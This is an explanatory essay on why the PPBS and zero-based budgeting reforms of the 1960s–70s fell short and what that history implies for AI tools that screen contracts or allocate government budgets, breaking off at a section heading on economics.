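# What the failures of PPBS and zero-based budgeting predict about AI in government budgeting

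## How government budgets are made, and what PPBS, zero-based budgeting and AI tools change

A government budget divides a limited sum of public money among purposes such as defense, health, schooling and roads. Officials build it mostly by adjusting last year's figures. In the 1960s and 1970s the US federal government tried twice to replace that habit with systematic analysis. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson ordered civilian agencies to adopt the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS), which groups spending by objective and compares ways of reaching each objective over several years. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter ordered zero-based budgeting (ZBB), under which managers justify and rank all their activities, old and new, at several levels of funding. Both reforms fell far short of their sponsors' promises, and the government abandoned each within about six years.

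Since 2025, officials have used artificial intelligence to choose contracts and grants to cancel, and researchers have tested whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can divide a whole budget. As with earlier reforms, the attraction is a review of all spending, including the part that usually passes without discussion. How useful the history of PPBS and ZBB is as a guide to these tools depends on what went wrong with those two reforms and which step in budgeting the software takes over.

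### The federal budget cycle

In the United States, only Congress can permit federal spending. It does so chiefly through appropriations, which are laws that let an agency spend a sum for a stated purpose. The president's formal role is more recent. It rests mainly on the Budget and Accounting Act of 1921, according to *The Executive Budget Process*, an overview by the Congressional Research Service. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), called the Bureau of the Budget until 1970, does the detailed work.

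Work on a budget starts well over a year before agencies can spend the money. In spring and summer, OMB sends agencies guidance on priorities and funding levels. Offices and bureaus inside each agency write their requests, and the agency's leaders combine them into one. They submit it to OMB in September, about 13 months before the fiscal year begins, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Executive Agencies in Budget Development*. The federal fiscal year runs from October to September and is numbered by the calendar year in which it ends. For fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, OMB's *Section 25—Summary of Requirements* (2025) set the deadline for first submissions at September 8, 2025.

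OMB's examiners, analysts who each follow particular agencies, review the requests in October and November. OMB then sends its decisions back to the agencies, a step called passback, and agencies can appeal. The calendar in the Office of Personnel Management's *Agency Planning Budget Performance and Workforce Alignment Framework* puts passback and appeals in late November and December. Agencies prepare their justifications for Congress in January, and the president must submit the budget by the first Monday in February.

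The president's budget, which arrives in February, is a set of recommendations that Congress need not adopt, according to the Congressional Research Service. The House and Senate write their own budget resolutions, which set overall spending levels but never become law. Congress provides the money through 12 regular appropriations bills. Subcommittees in each chamber hold hearings, where agency officials defend their requests, and then write the bills. Congress often fails to finish by October 1. It then passes continuing resolutions, which temporarily fund agencies whose regular bills are late (Congressional Research Service, 2025). These usually hold spending near the previous year's rate. Final action on the regular bills tends to come between December and May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Budget Process Timeline*.

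Once an appropriation becomes law, the execution phase begins. OMB apportions the money, releasing it for particular periods or projects, and agencies pay staff, sign contracts and award grants. A decision to cancel a contract therefore usually comes after Congress has approved the money.

Budget cycles overlap, so while an agency spends one year's appropriation, its officials are defending the next year's request before Congress and planning the budget for the year after. They have only a few months for each stage, and the same people often work on all of them.

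### The base and incremental budgeting

Few governments could review everything they do within that calendar, and most do not try. Incremental budgeting means setting this year's budget by making small changes to last year's, without reviewing all of it. A program's base is the part of its funding that everyone expects to continue. If a clinic received $40 million last year and asks for $42 million, the examiners and the subcommittee spend most of their time on the extra $2 million, and the $40 million goes through with little scrutiny.

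Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky (1966), in *A Theory of the Budgetary Process*, showed how regular the results were. They compared the requests of more than half of the non-defense agencies with the sums that Congress appropriated from 1947 through 1963. In its simplest form their theory consists of two equations:

Rₜ = b × Aₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Aₜ = a × Rₜ + vₜ

Aₜ₋₁ is the agency's appropriation last year, Rₜ is this year's request to Congress after the budget office has reviewed it, and Aₜ is this year's appropriation. The multipliers b and a differ between agencies but are stable over time. The terms u and v are each year's random deviations from the rule.

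Suppose an agency regularly asks for 10 percent more than it last received (b = 1.10) and Congress regularly grants 95 percent of the request (a = 0.95). An agency with $100 million asks for $110 million and receives $104.5 million. Multiplying a by b gives the yearly growth factor, 1.045, so after five years without disturbances the appropriation reaches about $124.6 million. The agency pads its request because it expects a cut, which Congress makes because it expects the request to be padded.

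Neither equation includes a term for what the agency achieves. People in the process may still have cared about results, because the equations describe only the agency's total, and programs inside it can gain or lose money while the total changes smoothly. A fixed multiplier also doesn't account for the occasional jump in a budget after a war or a major new law. But if last year's figure and two constants are enough to closely predict this year's figure, new evidence about programs is probably not changing the totals much.

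Critics regarded this as waste. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, set out their case in *Streamlining Zero-base Budgeting Will Benefit Decisionmaking* (1979). The critics argued that officials who adjust only at the margin miss trade-offs that deeper analysis might reveal, so total spending grows too large and the money goes to the wrong programs. PPBS and ZBB were both responses to this complaint. The designers of PPBS wanted to change the categories in which officials thought about spending, while ZBB's designers wanted to challenge the base directly.

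### How PPBS worked

PPBS began in the Department of Defense in 1961. Until then the military services had duplicated one another's planning and looked only one budget year ahead, according to GAO's *Performance Budgeting* (1997), a history of these reforms. The new system let defense officials compare different ways of carrying out the same military mission, and it extended the plan to five years.

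On August 25, 1965, Johnson announced that the rest of the government would follow. *PPBS comes to Washington* (Held, 1966) reports that he called the system "revolutionary". Held thought it sounded merely sensible, but that it might be both. Charles Schultze, the director of the Bureau of the Budget, sent out instructions in October. A copy survives with his *Letter to Honorable W. F. Raborn, Jr. from Charles L. Schultze* (1965), addressed to the head of the Central Intelligence Agency. The instructions were compulsory for 22 departments and agencies, and the Bureau encouraged 17 smaller ones to follow them. The work the instructions set out began with a new list of objectives and ended with an ordinary request for money.

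An agency first drew up its program structure, a list of its objectives with its activities and their costs sorted under them. The list had three levels. Program categories covered broad objectives, such as improving higher education. Subcategories covered narrower aims within each category, such as better training in engineering and science. Program elements, the lowest level, were the specific goods and services the agency would produce.

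One of Schultze's two illustrations was the Coast Guard, whose appropriation accounts were named for what the money bought, such as operating expenses, retired pay and reserve training. The proposed program structure grouped spending by purpose instead, under headings such as search and rescue, aids to navigation, law enforcement and merchant marine safety. In the other illustration, timber production, outdoor recreation, wildlife and water replaced the Forest Service's accounts for roads, trails and land purchases. Categories could also combine activities from different bureaus, so that those which might substitute for one another appeared together.

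Permanent analytic staffs then carried out what the Bureau called special studies of the programs, comparing the costs and benefits of different ways to reach an objective. Some studies examined a narrow question in depth, and others surveyed a whole field. Schultze gave the broad studies top priority, though he warned that a lack of information would often hamper them.

The results went into program memoranda, one a year for each program category. A memorandum set out the programs that the agency head recommended, their total cost, and how they differed from current programs. It compared them with the alternatives, including different levels of spending on the same program. It also had to state the assumptions behind the recommendation, name the main uncertainties, and show how the recommendation would change if those assumptions proved wrong. The Bureau used the memoranda and the special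 studies in its spring review, months before the detailed requests arrived in September. The review was scheduled early because, under the old practice, officials had crowded program reviews into a short period before the budget deadline.

Alongside the memoranda, each agency kept a Program and Financial Plan, which usually covered five years, or longer for slow undertakings such as timber. The plan listed money alongside physical quantities wherever the agency could find them, such as the number of young people in Job Corps training camps, hours of Spanish-language broadcasts on the Voice of America, and patients in federally supported mental hospitals. It assigned each program element all of its costs, including construction, research and running costs, whichever account the money came from. Every year the agency updated the plan and extended it by a year.

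The last step was to turn the plan back into appropriation accounts. Congress still voted money for operating expenses and construction, and Schultze's instructions left the form of requests to Congress unchanged. If the Coast Guard decided to expand search and rescue, its budget staff had to divide the increase between operating expenses, which covered crew and fuel, and acquisition and construction, which covered new vessels. Officials called this a crosswalk. In July 1967 the Bureau required one from every agency to ensure that the requests reflected the program decisions.

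Agencies thus kept two sets of budget categories. In 1965 Schultze had suggested that the activity schedules in the published budget might eventually change to fit the program structures. By 1968, according to GAO, the Bureau conceded that the two-track system was confusing and burdensome, and it asked agencies to consider changing their program structures to fit the appropriations instead. PPBS formally ended in civilian agencies in 1971, but the Department of Defense kept its own version and was still using it when GAO wrote in 1997.

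### How zero-based budgeting worked

Modern ZBB came from business. Peter Pyhrr, a manager at Texas Instruments, led its introduction there in 1969 and described it in the *Harvard Business Review* the following year. Carter, the newly elected governor of Georgia, read the article. According to D Magazine, a Dallas monthly, he announced in his inaugural address in January 1971 that Georgia would be the first state to adopt the method, and he hired Pyhrr to design the process. Pyhrr finished the job within a year.

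As president, Carter repeated the order for federal agencies. His memorandum of February 14, 1977, told them to use ZBB for their fiscal 1979 requests, and OMB issued the detailed rules on April 19. *An Analysis of Initial Efforts to Implement Zero-Base Budgeting* (Kleiner, 1977), an Air Force Institute of Technology thesis, reprints both documents. ZBB replaced the executive branch's existing method of preparing requests, whereas PPBS had run alongside it. The material that went to Congress stayed the same.

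The rules started from decision units, which were programs or offices whose managers made real choices about how much to spend and what work to do. OMB warned against units so small that they multiplied paperwork or so large that they hid important choices. Each unit normally had to fit within a single appropriation account and follow the existing organization. ZBB therefore avoided part of the crosswalk problem, but activities with the same purpose stayed separate if different offices ran them.

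The manager of each unit then looked for other ways to meet its objective and normally chose the best. For that method, the manager wrote a set of decision packages. A decision package is a form, at most two pages long under the federal rules, that states what one activity would do and cost at one funding level. Every set had to include a minimum level, below which the activity could make no useful contribution, and usually a current level, which paid for the present level of service. Managers could add levels between these two or above the current one. Each package after the first covered only the additional money and results, so the packages added up to the unit's full request. In the minimum package, the manager also had to explain what would happen if the unit received nothing.

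A 1979 GAO study of governments and companies found that, despite its name, organizations using zero-based budgeting generally did not start from zero. They treated some activities as essential and focused on priorities and alternative funding levels for the rest.

Managers then ranked their packages by priority. A unit's minimum package always ranked above that unit's own additions, which made no sense without it, but it could rank below other units' additions. If a minimum package ranked too low to receive money, the unit would lose all its funding. In this respect ZBB, at least on paper, went further than any trimming of last year's budget.

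The rankings then moved up the hierarchy. Each higher manager merged the lists from below and could reorder, revise, delete or add packages. An agency could also consolidate many packages into a few broader ones so that those at the top had less to read. A consolidated minimum package did not have to include every minimum package beneath it, so a small program could disappear at this stage too.

When the available total became known, officials funded packages in order from the top of the final list until the money ran out. Kleiner suggested ranking only the packages near the expected cut-off, since it hardly matters whether an item comes 20th or 21st when the first 100 are certain to be funded.

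OMB revised the zero-based budgeting procedure in 1978, and the next administration withdrew the requirement on August 7, 1981. Parts of it lasted longer, and GAO notes that agencies still had to show three levels of funding until 1994.

### A worked example

Suppose a local government now spends $40 million on a clinic, $30 million on a job-training program and $30 million on a road-repair program. Next year it will have $94 million, $6 million less than it spends today. Under incremental budgeting, officials might cut each program by 6 percent, to $37.6 million, $28.2 million and $28.2 million, without having to decide which program matters most.

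Under ZBB the three managers first write minimum packages, at $32 million, $24 million and $24 million. These are 80 percent of current cost, which is realistic: many federal managers set their minimums at a flat share of current funding, generally between 75 and 90 percent. The minimums add up to $80 million and leave $14 million. Restoring current service would take another $8 million for the clinic and $6 million for each of the other two, $20 million in all, so one restoration has to go. One possible ranking looks like this:

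| Rank | Decision package | Cost ($m) | Running total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clinic, minimum | 32 | 32 |
| 2 | Job training, minimum | 24 | 56 |
| 3 | Road repair, minimum | 24 | 80 |
| 4 | Clinic, restore current level | 8 | 88 |
| 5 | Job training, restore current level | 6 | 94 |
| | *Cut-off line at $94m* | | |
| 6 | Road repair, restore current level | 6 | 100 |

Road repair takes the whole cut and falls to $24 million. If the fifth and sixth packages change places, job training takes the cut instead. If the clinic's restoration comes last, the other two restorations use $12 million. The remaining $2 million won't cover the clinic's $8 million package, so someone has to write a smaller package or leave the money unspent. Road repair would close if the budget were only $90 million and its minimum package ranked fifth, below both of the other programs' restorations. The first four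 packages would cost $70 million, leaving $20 million for a minimum package that costs $24 million.

The arithmetic is easy once the ranking exists, but the procedure has no formula for producing the ranking. Somebody has to judge whether $6 million of road repair is worth more than $6 million of job training. Given the same $94 million, PPBS analysts would have placed the three programs under health, employment and transport and asked, for instance, whether a mobile clinic could treat the same patients for less over five years. Such analysis might make each program cheaper or better, but somebody would still have to choose among health, employment and transport.

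### Three kinds of AI tool

PPBS and ZBB changed the papers officials prepared and the order they prepared them in, but people still made every proposal. An AI budget tool is an AI system that proposes what to fund or cut, so the first proposal comes from software. There are two kinds of these tools, and they do quite different jobs.

A screening tool reads descriptions of contracts or grants one at a time and gives each a label such as "keep" or "cancel". In 2025, one such program marked Department of Veterans Affairs contracts for possible cancellation. Like ZBB, a screening tool can cover the base, because it reviews old commitments as readily as new ones. Unlike ZBB, it has no funding levels, ranking or cut-off line. In the example above, it might mark a third of the clinic's contracts for cleaning, software and temporary nurses. The saving would depend on what those contracts were worth,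 and could be far more or far less than the missing $6 million. A screening tool can also be used during the execution phase, after Congress has appropriated the money and outside the yearly round of requests and hearings.

An allocation tool divides a total among programs. Given the three programs and the $94 million, it returns an amount for each. This replaces ZBB's ranking and cut-off line in a single step. The amounts also imply how much one program's benefits count against another's, a judgment ZBB's ranking left to managers, whether or not anyone has told the model how to weigh them. Researchers have so far studied this kind of allocation mainly by experiment, for instance by asking language models to divide a social budget among competing programs.

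Other systems only summarize or draft text. In 2025 the General Services Administration, the government's property and purchasing agency, gave its staff a chatbot for tasks such as writing emails and condensing text. Such a chatbot does not propose cuts, so it is not an AI budget tool in the strict sense. In a budget office it could draft a decision package or shorten a program memorandum, work that took up much of the staff time under PPBS and ZBB. The distinction between these systems and budget tools depends partly on how people use them. If an examiner reads a one-paragraph summary instead of a forty-page justification, whatever the summary leaves out can no longer affect the decision, even though the software has recommended nothing.

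## In what sense the two reforms failed

People who call PPBS and zero-based budgeting failures mean different things. Some mean that government spending did not fall. Others mean that money stayed with the programs that already had it, or that officials knew no more than before when making decisions. Still others simply mean that the government abandoned the procedure. A reform can fail in one of these ways but not another. For example, officials may learn a great deal about a program and still give it the same amount as last year, and a new administration may drop a procedure that was working.

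The same goes for AI budget tools. An office that cancels contracts because software has labeled them wasteful might cut spending within weeks, while its officials know no more about the contracts than they did before. Whether that would repeat the failure of the 1970s depends on which meaning one has in mind. The old reforms came out roughly like this:

| What "failure" could mean | PPBS in civilian agencies | ZBB |
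|---|---|---|
| Spending did not fall | Spending rose, for many reasons besides PPBS | No significant savings in the first year |
| Money did not move between programs | Little direct evidence either way | Some shifts inside agencies, by their own account; overall budget about as expected without ZBB |
| Decisions were no better informed | Better in some agencies than in others | Clearer priorities, little new evidence about results |
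| The government abandoned the procedure | Yes, in 1971, except in Defense | Yes, in 1981, though fragments lasted until 1994 |

### Total spending

It is unfair to judge PPBS by whether spending fell. Schultze instructed agencies to compare ways of reaching an objective, and an honest comparison can favor a larger program as easily as a smaller one. Federal spending rose in every year that civilian agencies used the system, but those years also included the Vietnam War and the start of Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans, so nobody can know what spending would have been without PPBS.

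ZBB raised higher hopes of savings, partly because of its name. In *An Evaluation of the Initial Year of Zero-Base Budgeting in the Federal Government*, Sherlekar and Dean (1980) examined its first year in ten departments and six agencies, which together held 74 percent of the government's $560 billion in budget authority (the legal permission to commit money). They scored what the agencies had reported to OMB against 11 criteria. They found no significant savings in the fiscal 1979 budgets, but added that ZBB was not meant to produce any.

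Much of the budget was beyond ZBB's control in any case. Agencies told OMB that ZBB did little for "uncontrollable" programs, whose cost follows from existing law, such as benefits the government must pay to everyone who qualifies. A manager can write a minimum package for a pension program, but even if it is ranked low, the government must still pay the pensions. The agencies considered the time they spent on such packages wasted.

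In *The Road from ZBB*, the budget specialist Allen Schick (1978) used the published budget to reach a similar view of the total. Spending was to grow by $40 billion in fiscal 1979, and mandatory inflation and workload increases accounted for all but $8 billion of that. The remaining fifth was what officials chose to add minus what they chose to cut. It could in principle have resulted from large cuts and equally large additions, but Schick did not think it did. He judged that the budget came out just about where incremental budgeting would have put it.

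### Whether money moved

Sherlekar and Dean seem to disagree with Schick, because they reported that ZBB did shift resources toward higher-priority activities. Both findings can be true, since a shift inside an agency doesn't change its total. If a department with a $200 million budget moves $5 million from one office's training courses to another office's safety inspections, its budget is still $200 million. A federal budget could contain thousands of such shifts, and its agency totals could still look like last year's plus inflation.

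The evidence for those shifts is weak, though. It comes from agencies reporting to the same office that had ordered the reform. The claim is also close to true by definition, since managers using ZBB fund the activities they have ranked as higher priorities. Showing that money moved would require the previous year's figures for the same activities, and some reason to think the shift would not have happened anyway.

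The equations of Davis and colleagues offer a benchmark for agency totals. A researcher could estimate the multipliers a and b from the years before the reform, apply them to the last appropriation and compare the prediction with what the agency received. The agency in the earlier example, which regularly turns $100 million into $104.5 million, would show no sign of ZBB if it got $104 million in the first ZBB year. If it got $90 million, and many other agencies were also unusually far from their predictions, something had changed. But this would not show that ZBB was the cause, because fiscal 1979 was also the first budget that Carter's administration prepared from the start, and new presidents move money for their own reasons.

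Some critics thought even Schick was too kind. *Application of ZBB*, a review of the surveys and commentary on zero-based budgeting in government, cites Hammond and Knott, who argued in 1980 that ZBB either does not work in the public sector or changes so much in use that it amounts to traditional incremental budgeting. They also agreed with an earlier critic, Anthony, that the good parts of ZBB were old and the new parts were bad. Their first claim is hard to disprove, because if every version that officials manage to operate counts as incremental, no experience could show ZBB succeeding.

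But the way agencies set minimum levels partly supports the critics. Most agencies in Sherlekar and Dean's sample used an arbitrary flat percentage, as the managers in the earlier example did, to treat all their units alike. A manager who writes a package at 80 percent of last year's money never has to ask which work the government could do without, or whether 30 percent would cover what matters. A procedure meant to question last year's figure therefore still starts from it. Sherlekar and Dean concluded that preset minimums may have ruled out the zero-base analysis on which the method rested.

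PPBS left even less evidence about the movement of money, partly because its program plans and the appropriation accounts used different categories. The accounts would show that the Coast Guard's operating expenses had gone up, but not whether it had shifted money toward search and rescue. The program plans recorded such a shift, but Congress did not vote on those plans.

### Whether decisions were better informed

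PPBS most deserves to be judged by this standard, since its purpose was to supply analysis. The fullest contemporary account is Keith Marvin and Andrew Rouse's *The Status of PPB in Federal Agencies* (1969), published in a volume on the system by the Joint Economic Committee of Congress. Their survey covered 16 domestic agencies, drew on more than 400 interviews and estimated that PPB work occupied about 2,500 full-time-equivalent staff, or some 150 per agency.

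Marvin and Rouse found that PPBS had gone further in some agencies than in others. They sorted the agencies into five groups and weighed 13 factors that might explain the differences. The attitude of the agency's head mattered most. The agencies all worked from the same instructions, so those cannot explain the differences. A head who asked for studies and used them gave the analysts a reason to write good ones, while under an indifferent head the same program memoranda were a formality.

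The cause may also run the other way, since agency heads probably came to favor analysis where it suited the agency's work and early studies turned out well. Interviewed staff may also find it easier to credit or blame the head than to point to missing data. Even so, if some civilian agencies made real use of PPBS, then whatever went wrong elsewhere was not inherent in the idea of program analysis.

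Marvin and Rouse found that some agencies measured intermediate outputs, the things a program produces along the way, instead of its benefits. Suppose two job-training courses cost the same. The first graduates 5,000 people and raises their yearly earnings by $500 each, a gain of $2.5 million a year. The second graduates 2,000 people and raises their yearly earnings by $2,000 each, a gain of $4 million a year. An analyst who counts graduates instead of earnings will recommend the first course, even though the second has the larger benefit. Whichever measure the analyst uses, the agency has a program structure, a staff and a quantified comparison, and could report that it had carried out its instructions.

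ZBB produced a different kind of information, mainly about which activities managers valued. A department head who saw job training ranked above road repair learned what a manager preferred, but not whether the training got anyone a job. The agencies in Sherlekar and Dean's study rated the ranking of programs as ZBB's most useful feature, followed by managers' participation in decisions and trade-offs within and across programs. In most cases, participation brought managers into closer contact with the top of the agency and gave them a better grasp of the organization's goals. On the whole, agencies considered ZBB an effective tool, though most also thought it took too much time and effort.

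Schick called the speed with which agencies installed ZBB a remarkable success. It was an unusual one because most agencies built their core budget estimates on ZBB rather than merely attaching it to the old forms. He explained that they could do so quickly because ZBB changed neither "the rules of evidence" for budgeting nor the structure of the choices. Agencies that already budgeted by program made their programs the decision units, and those that budgeted by office used their offices. They didn't have to produce a new kind of proof that an activity deserved money. PPBS had required such proof, which helps explain why it took hold so unevenly.

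In *Memorandum From the President on Zero-Base Budgeting*, sent to agency heads on April 14, 1978, Carter (1978) wrote that ZBB had helped him and other reviewers allocate limited resources among worthy programs. His praise is weak evidence because he had ordered the reform, but his complaints are more useful because he had every reason to leave them out. He wrote that most agencies needed to pay more attention to their objectives and to more efficient ways of reaching them. He also wanted more work on minimum levels, which agencies had filled in by percentage. He acknowledged that some agencies had prepared both ZBB and traditional justifications, and told them to use ZBB alone for fiscal 1980. In its study the following year, GAO still thought the ideas behind ZBB could help if agencies applied them appropriately.

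### What outlived the procedures

Both reforms failed as procedures, at least outside the Defense Department. The federal government had not used ZBB for nearly 40 years when *Time to Revisit Zero-Based Budgeting?* (Rolandi, 2020) appeared. Whether PPBS disappeared as completely is disputed.

The case for PPBS's survival comes from Harry Havens's *Looking Back at PPBS* (1977). Havens had spent ten years in the budget bureau and its successor, OMB, before moving to GAO. He described PPBS as both an administrative process, made up of five-year plans, issue papers and crosswalks, and an analytical concept, a rational way of deciding how much public money to spend on what. He conceded most of the criticism of the process. The government had launched it without enough planning and had never joined it to the existing budget process. Its promoters often shut out the budget staff, hinting that they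 should stick to counting beans, and so lost the people who best understood how agencies actually divide money.

Havens argued that PPBS largely survived its cancellation in a changed form. Budget staff in OMB and the agencies had found it useful to demand explicit statements of costs, benefits, trade-offs and future effects, and they kept doing so as part of the ordinary budget round. He thought PPBS became effective partly because people stopped thinking of it as special. He also saw its ideas in the Congressional Budget Act of 1974, under which Congress set overall totals in a coordinated way, projected the results of its actions five years ahead and ordered special studies of the decisions before it.

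Havens had worked inside the system he was defending, and he gave no count of decisions that the surviving analysis had changed. The resemblance to the 1974 act also has another possible explanation. As Havens himself noted, Congress wanted a more active part in making policy, so it might have asked for projections and studies even if PPBS had never existed. His distinction between process and concept is still sound, because the date when officials stopped filling in a form is weak evidence that they stopped thinking in the way it required.

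Havens also described an ideal he called the ultimate black box, a computer that would replace all human judgment and produce the distribution of funds that did the greatest good for the greatest number. Very few of those involved ever expected this, he said. They knew that hardly any program has precise figures for its costs or benefits, and that people often disagree about which effects are costs and which are benefits. Johnson had an enormous appetite for information and wanted more of it before deciding, but he had no intention of handing over the decision. Havens blamed the early advocates for leaving the opposite impression. He thought budget reforms follow a regular cycle in which supporters oversell a useful idea to win acceptance, the answers turn out fuzzy, and critics then condemn the technique for missing goals that no sensible person should have set for it.

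Havens defended PPBS by saying that it only supplied information and left politicians to choose. That defense works for a chatbot that summarizes a program memorandum for an examiner, but it applies poorly to an allocation tool, which is much closer to the black box than anything the PPBS staffs had. When a model produces an amount for each program, someone must decide to depart from a set of figures that is already complete.

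### Sixty years of PPBS in Defense

The Department of Defense renamed its version of PPBS Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE) and still uses it to build its request to Congress. Congress created a 14-member commission in a fiscal 2022 law to examine the process. The commission worked for two years, and its members and staff conducted more than 400 interviews, about as many as Marvin and Rouse had for the civilian agencies.

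Judged by whether it informs decisions, the Defense Department's PPBE process is far from a failure. The Commission on PPBE Reform's *Final Report* (2024) credits it with much of what its founders wanted. According to the report, the process has let leaders identify and analyze the main resource questions and made them consider costs over several years. It has also given many parts of the department a hearing, which helps produce proposals that officials can defend before Congress.

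The commission complained that the system was slow and poorly linked to strategy. Guidance documents were often late, and because officials often wrote them by consensus, they sometimes failed to direct anyone to do anything. The offices responsible for analysis lacked the staff, tools, training and time for the number of decisions they had to support, so major questions reached senior leaders too late for much analysis. The commission also described the crosswalk problem, which Schultze's staff would have recognized from the 1960s and which has lasted as long as the system. Budgets still go to Congress by appropriation title and by branch of the department, not by military capability, which makes it hard to connect the money with the strategy.

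The commission recommended replacing PPBE with a Defense Resourcing System made up of three processes: strategy, resource allocation and execution. It also wanted money to stay available for longer and officials to have more freedom to move it during the year. But the commissioners adapted their vision from the six principles behind the original PPBS, keeping the demands for explicit criteria of national interest, a choice among explicit and feasible alternatives, and a comparison of costs and benefits over several years. This fits Havens's account, since they proposed to end the procedure but keep its analysis.

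The Department of Defense has not replaced the process so far. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the commission marked half of its 28 recommendations as critical, and its chair, Robert Hale, warned that carrying them all out could take up to five years. The last recommendation on the Congressional Research Service's list is to create a team to carry out the others, and Congress required such a team in its defense policy law for fiscal 2025. The department's *DoD PPBE Reform Implementation Plan*, issued in January 2025, was milder, citing a need to "continuously improve" the existing process.

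In July the department asked Congress for several changes in *FY 2026 President's Budget Activities and Proposals* (2025). One would have kept 5 percent of each main operating appropriation available for two years. The whole sum now expires after one year, and officials who must spend money by September or lose it tend to spend some of it badly. Another change would have raised the limit on what the department can move within its accounts without prior approval from Congress, from $15 million to $25 million for research, $30 million for operations and $40 million for procurement.

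In January 2026, congressional negotiators approved all 13 of the Army's requests to merge budget lines but refused its request for higher limits on moving money, according to Federal News Network's *Congress pushes back on parts of DoD's acquisition reform agenda* (2026). They wrote that changes to the structure of appropriations were "premature" until the department had fully used the flexibility it already had. Although the department has the longest record of budget analysis in the government, the negotiators said they had seen no compelling justification or "quantitative analysis" for such changes.

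In mid-2026 the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, still described its aim as modernizing PPBE. The process has outlasted a bipartisan recommendation to replace it, which is a reason not to treat its survival as proof of its worth. A process that produces a huge organization's budget every year is hard to abandon, whatever its faults. AEI's *Durable Defense* (2026), by the defense analyst Mackenzie Eaglen, warns more broadly that the Pentagon's current reforms will not last without sustained support and structural change. The civilian version of PPBS never became entrenched in this way, because agencies already had a working budget process when it arrived, and that process continued after PPBS ended.

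### The British zero-based review of 2025

In June 2025 the British government set departmental budgets for several years in a Spending Review. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) describes it as the first zero-based review in nearly 18 years. Departments examined their existing policies line by line. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, welcomed this because some earlier reviews had failed to examine existing spending closely.

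The Resolution Foundation's *A healthy State?* (2025) points out that Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, had already raised spending for that year and the year before, and that the new plans built on this higher baseline rather than starting from zero. The review was not meant to lower total spending. Measured from 2023–24 across the whole Parliament, health and care received most of the increase. Favoring the health service is a long-standing political priority in Britain, and identifying it did not require a line-by-line review.

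The review went further than its American predecessor by naming savings. *Departments agree 16% admin savings and 5% total efficiencies* (Markson, 2025) reports that each department identified savings and efficiencies of at least 5 percent by 2028–29 and would put the money toward its main priorities. Administration budgets were to fall by 16 percent by 2029–30, which would move money from central offices to public services. The annual efficiencies in day-to-day spending came to £13.8 billion.

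A new unit, the Office for Value for Money, helped set the targets. Its *Departmental Efficiency Plans* distinguished technical efficiency, meaning more output for the same money or the same output for less, from stopping an activity. The Office expected efficiency gains of at least 1 percent a year, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review 2025*. For a department that spends £10 billion, the 5 percent target means finding £500 million. Efficiency gains of 1 percent a year for three years would provide about £300 million of that without stopping any activity.

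So a large part of this zero-based review was about doing the same things more cheaply. The Institute for Government welcomed the publication of the plans but noted that many of them relied on work already under way. The health service, for instance, counted on wider use of surgical hubs, a program that had been running for years. Some of the savings may therefore be old ones that departments published for the first time. Officials did have to write down where the savings would come from, which earlier governments had mostly left vague. It will not be clear until 2029 whether the savings were achieved.

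### The carry-over test

Predicting anything about AI from the failures of PPBS and ZBB requires answering three questions about each suspected cause, which together make up the carry-over test. Did the cause make PPBS or ZBB fail in one of the four senses? Is it also present when a government uses an AI budget tool? If so, does AI weaken it, strengthen it or move it to another step in the process?

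Havens blamed much of the trouble with PPBS on the separation of analysis from ordinary budgeting. His account supports this, since budget staff made better use of the analysis once it was part of their own work. Under ZBB, however, the new forms replaced the old requests, and the budget still came out about where Schick would have expected it without them. Separation may explain why officials ignored PPBS studies, but it can't be the main reason that budgets changed so little under both reforms.

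Some uses of AI are separated from the ordinary budget process in the same way. A chatbot that an OMB examiner uses during the fall review is part of that process. A screening tool that labels contracts in the middle of the fiscal year is outside it, and the budget staff who know why a contract exists may never see the label. Others could ignore an isolated PPBS analyst's memorandum, but an isolated team with a screening tool may work for officials who can cancel a contract that week. The separation that used to make analysis ineffective could now lead officials to act on badly informed analysis, so for this cause of failure the answer to the last question is that AI moves the harm.

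The most obvious limit of the test is the small number of cases. Five causes could plausibly explain the old results: programs had no common measure, measures drifted away from goals, officials received more paper than they could read, nobody knew what a cut would do, and people with a stake in the old allocation resisted. Each cause can be present or absent, which gives 32 possible combinations, but there are only two main cases. Both reforms also seem to have suffered from all five causes at once, so they may be two observations of the same combination. Nor are the cases independent, since the same government tried both within 12 years and the same budget office ran them.

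PPBS and ZBB are also famous because they failed, and choosing cases by their outcome can mislead. If nine out of ten failed budget reforms had overloaded officials with paperwork, but nine out of ten successful reforms had done so just as much, overload would not help predict which reforms fail. Nobody has such figures, but reforms that lasted or were tried elsewhere provide a partial check. PPBS has lasted six decades at Defense despite late guidance and overstretched analysts, so those faults are not fatal everywhere, although Defense also had problems better suited to analysis. Cities and states tried ZBB too, and *Zero Base Budgeting* (Schick and Hatry, 1982) drew on interviews with several hundred public officials in four cities and four states.

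Answers about AI also go out of date faster than answers about budgets. A model that cannot read a long contract this year may read it easily next year, while a legislator's reasons for protecting a hospital back home change much more slowly. Predictions based on how people behave around a tool should therefore last longer than those based on the tool's current limits.

With so few cases, the best evidence comes from tracing each step between a cause and its effect. In zero-based budgeting, for example, agencies recorded in their own accounts each step from OMB's rule on minimum levels to the unquestioned base, and a reader can check whether the same steps occur when software proposes the cut. A supposed cause deserves much less weight if the only evidence for it is a bad outcome.

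## Comparing programs that have no common measure

In *The Lack of a Budgetary Theory* (1940), V. O. Key, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, complained that American writers on budgeting had focused on forms and procedures and neglected the basic problem: on what basis should a government give x dollars to activity A instead of activity B? He wrote in a note that budget reviewers who had no measure of performance went through each request item by item, passing judgment on three clerks, two messengers and seven stenographers. Key hoped that better measures of efficiency would turn their attention from such details to the relative value of different services.

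But he did not expect measurement to settle the question. *A Century of Public Budgeting Reform* (Kelly, 2005) quotes his conclusion that the best use of public funds comes down to "value preferences between ends lacking a common denominator". Officials can state all costs in dollars, but benefits usually have no common unit. If a clinic prevents hospital stays and a road program prevents injuries, counting both doesn't show how many prevented stays are worth one prevented injury.

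### Lewis's answer from economics

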